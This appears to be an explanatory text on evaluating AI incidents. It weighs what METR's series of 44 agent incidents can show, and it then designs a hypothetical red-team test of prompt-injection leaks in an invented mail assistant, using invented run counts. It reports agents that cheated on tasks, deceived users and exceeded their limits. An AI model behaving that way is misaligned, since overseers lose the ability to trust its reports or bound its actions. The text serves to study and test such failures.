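The series is good evidence that such incidents recur. It includes 44 incidents from several sources, enough to support The Decoder's summary, "This isn't a one-off". The incidents also vary. In 25, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the incidents are less artificial than many laboratory examples.

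The series has no count of all the runs from which the incidents came, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's reports, perhaps because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors, so the series can't be used to compare companies either. METR picked the 18 incidents from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The 25 deceptive incidents make up 57% of the collection, but the share among all incidents could be much lower if deception makes an incident more interesting. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld far worse incidents.

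The 44 incidents can't show that hard tasks cause such behaviour either, since agents that behaved well may have faced equally hard ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions, but the incidents alone don't justify that word. The report has better support for it in a separate figure, the share of apparently successful runs on very long tasks in which the agent had cheated. That figure has a denominator, although it excludes failed runs.

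### Five tests of the mail assistant

The red team can test its warning about other assistants by changing one thing at a time. If it went straight from A to another supplier's product, the model, software and tools would all change at once, and the team couldn't tell which mattered. The next table shows invented results from 200 runs of each setup. Before each set of runs, the team has 20 practice attempts to adapt its message, so that it is less likely to fail just because the old wording didn't suit the new setup.

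| Test | What the team changes | Leaks in 200 runs | Reading of "systemic" it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | 50 | Repetition |
| New task | A books meetings, then pays invoices | 44 and 38 | Spread across tasks |
| New model | A's software runs on three other models | 60, 21 and 0 | Spread across models |
| New software | A's original model runs in assistants B and C | 47 and 9 | Spread across products |
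| Remove F | A and B each settle their plan before reading any mail | 0 and 1 | Shared design |

The results for meetings and invoices extend the claim to those two tasks, but not to all of A's work, because the team didn't choose the tasks by sampling from A's work.

The attack failed every time on one of the other models. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and a better attacker might raise it. The team can say that the weakness affects at least three of the four models it has tried, but not that every model has it.

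Assistant C leaked much less often than B, although both ran on the same model. Real agents differ in this way too. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) kept the model the same and tested attacks on different agent software from that used to build them. The attacks' average success rates on two measures were 71.55% and 62.99%, but vulnerability varied substantially with the software. If C has a filter for outgoing mail, the team could switch it off to see whether the leaks rise to B's level. If they do, the team would know that C has the same underlying weakness and that the filter usually contains it.

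The last test needs a control, because settling the plan in advance changes more than the boundary between instructions and mail. The team could build a second version of A that has the same extra planning step but still lets the mail change the plan. If that version leaks as often as the original, the planning step by itself isn't what stops the leaks. The team should also check that each version still completes its ordinary tasks.

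Suppose instead that removing F stops the leaks in A, but B still leaks at a rate of 40 in 200. The missing boundary would still explain A's leaks, and the weakness would still occur in more than one product. But most of B's leaks would have some other cause, and the team would have to look for it in B's transcripts before concluding that A and B share a single design fault.
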